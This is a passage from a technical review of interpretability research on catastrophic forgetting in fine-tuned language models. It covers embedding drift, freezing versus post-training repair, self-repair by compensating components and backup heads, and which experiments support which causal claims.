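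Han and colleagues' experiments on output embeddings show that preventing a change can have a very different effect from undoing it. Freezing the embedding parameters with the smallest gradients during training prevented 31–51% of the forgetting in five models. In three models, 66–81% of the squared movement of embeddings for tokens absent from the Korean text was in one shared direction. Han and colleagues tried to repair finished models by subtracting different fractions of this shared movement, but the best fraction recovered only 0.7% of the forgetting in OLMo, 2.5% in Qwen and 4.6% in Pythia-1.4B.

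To find out why, they removed either all of the shared movement or all of the remaining movement from the same embeddings:

| Model | Forgetting, shared movement removed | Korean learning | Forgetting, remaining movement removed | Korean learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +2% | −19% | +139% | −2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | +10% | −134% | +74% | −2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | −2% | −8% | +60% | −1% |

Removing the shared movement barely helped the old domains and harmed the new one, leaving OLMo worse at Korean than before the training. Removing the rest of the movement made forgetting much worse. Han and colleagues conclude that this remaining movement contains adjustments that protect the old abilities while the embeddings drift. Editing the model after training removes the drift but disrupts those adjustments or leaves them without a purpose. Freezing prevents the drift, so the adjustments are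 never needed.

The adjustments seem to form early. In a Qwen run with a little replay, resetting the embeddings of the absent tokens to their original values increased forgetting by 12% after 6.7 million tokens and by 69% after 40 million.

The comparison between prevention and repair is inexact. In Pythia-1.4B, with the same learning rate and amount of text, freezing prevented 34% of the forgetting and the best edit recovered 4.6%, but freezing covered about 81 million parameters and the edit about 32 million. Other repairs can work better. In a Qwen run, again with a little replay, moving all the weights 5% of the way back to the base model recovered 11% of the forgetting and lost 1% of the learning. Moving them halfway back recovered 81% and lost 30%. Much of the damage was therefore reversible, but only by an edit that moved the drift and the adjustments together, so it can't show where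 the damage was.

A successful repair doesn't locate the damage either, as the edit that restored refusals in a medical model showed.

A repair can also fail because it restores the wrong property. Sang-Il Han corrupted Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, then trained them to match the original models' representations. CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, reached about 0.99 at each layer, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 100 to 10,000 times the original's. Training on the original model's output probabilities instead brought perplexity to within about 1% of the original's, although the representations were no better aligned. One likely reason perplexity stayed high despite the high CKA is that rotating representations leaves CKA unchanged but disrupts the model components that read them.

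Masip and colleagues tried a more direct repair in their vision transformer. They built a new final layer for each old task from the current directions of its features, weighted by how important each feature had been when the network learned the task. If the features had only changed direction, this should have restored accuracy. It did for the first task but hardly helped with the others, and they attribute the poor results to fading. However, a final layer built from the features' directions also picks up any other features that overlap with them, and the crosscoder's estimates of the directions may be poor. So the failure on the later tasks doesn't establish that their features had faded.

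Intervening at different times during training could help show whether undoing drift afterward would work as well as preventing it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), researchers held chosen activations fixed while a small transformer learned, because comparing saved checkpoints gives only correlational evidence about learning. A study of forgetting could hold the representation fixed for only the first 500 steps in one run, and only after them in another. If early protection prevents the forgetting and late protection doesn't, the drift probably did its damage by causing changes elsewhere in the model, and undoing it in the finished model may achieve little.

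### How compensation hides causes and creates false ones

A trained model can also compensate for a disabled layer without further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late feed-forward blocks suppressed it less. For most prompts and layers, disabling a layer lowered the answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed.

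Researchers have since disagreed about how this self-repair works. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of it to a small number of neurons but found signs of other mechanisms. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components counteract a signal all the time, and that removing the signal removes what they were responding to, so no component needs to switch on for self-repair to occur.

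They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons carried just over half of each model's preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of the signal in these neurons from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured what each later component contributed to the right answer, and fitted the line

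contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the component's contribution without the signal, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of those, γ was negative, meaning they opposed the signal. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. The 81 components were chosen because their outputs directly favoured or suppressed words for true and false, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

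A component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 at normal signal strength, 1 when the signal is halved and 2 when it is gone. It would look like a dormant backup, even though its weights and how it responds to the signal never change. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the main component is working.

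Backup heads can conceal damage to a circuit. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the task with two names, disabling the three main name movers lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Disabling the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Suppose that fine-tuning has disabled all eleven heads. An investigator who copies only the three damaged main heads into the base model would see a drop of about 11% and might dismiss them as a cause. Copying only the backups might cause an even smaller drop. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination: when several similar causes act at once, tests that change one at a time systematically miss them. Freezing experiments have the same weakness, because training may still cause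 forgetting by another route when one is blocked.

Compensation can also make an unchanged component look rewired. If fine-tuning halves a signal in the lower layers, the component with own = 2 and γ = −2 goes from contributing nothing to contributing 1. A circuit search on the fine-tuned model may now include it, and disabling it harms the task. An investigator could conclude that fine-tuning rewired the circuit to use this component, although its weights are the same and it is reducing the damage. This mistake is easier to make because circuits are not unique.

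Testing components in groups reduces both risks. Gong and colleagues measure a candidate's effect before and after disabling the main components and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. For a candidate u and one main component s, the corresponding interaction is

effect of disabling both − effect of disabling u − effect of disabling s.

Ranking heads by this kind of growth identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on which three heads were disabled first. Disabling other sets of three did similar damage, but the AUC was then about 0.40.

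Graded interventions also help. Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing an activation with zero or an average removes a different amount of the signal on each prompt. An investigator comparing two models could instead mix their activations in several proportions. If a later component's response grows steadily with the proportion, the component probably already responded to that signal before fine-tuning, so there is no need to suppose that fine-tuning gave it a new role.

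### The test each claim requires

A claim about drift can be true while a closely related one is false. In the example with the 30-degree gap, drift occurred, and it was sufficient for a loss, since the base reader scored only 50% on the rotated features. Yet undoing the drift left the fine-tuned model at 75%. A diagnosis should therefore state which of the following claims it makes:

| Claim | Test it requires | What a positive result leaves open |
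|---|---|---|
| Drift occurred | Run both models on the same old-task inputs and compare their states at a stated boundary, with and without a fitted rotation | Whether the reader followed the drift, and whether the drift affected the answers |
| Drift was necessary for the loss | Repeat the fine-tuning with the representation held fixed, compare the runs at equal new-task performance, and include a control that restricts training equally elsewhere | Whether changes in the reader were necessary too, and whether drift is the damage in the finished model |
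| Drift was sufficient for the loss | Run the base model's upper layers on the fine-tuned model's states, and check the hybrid on tasks that both models do well | Whether the fine-tuned reader had adapted to the drift, and whether the reader's changes would have caused the same loss alone |
| Undoing drift repairs the model | Run the fine-tuned model's upper layers on the base model's states for the old task | Whether preventing the drift would have prevented the loss, and whether the repaired model can still do the new task |
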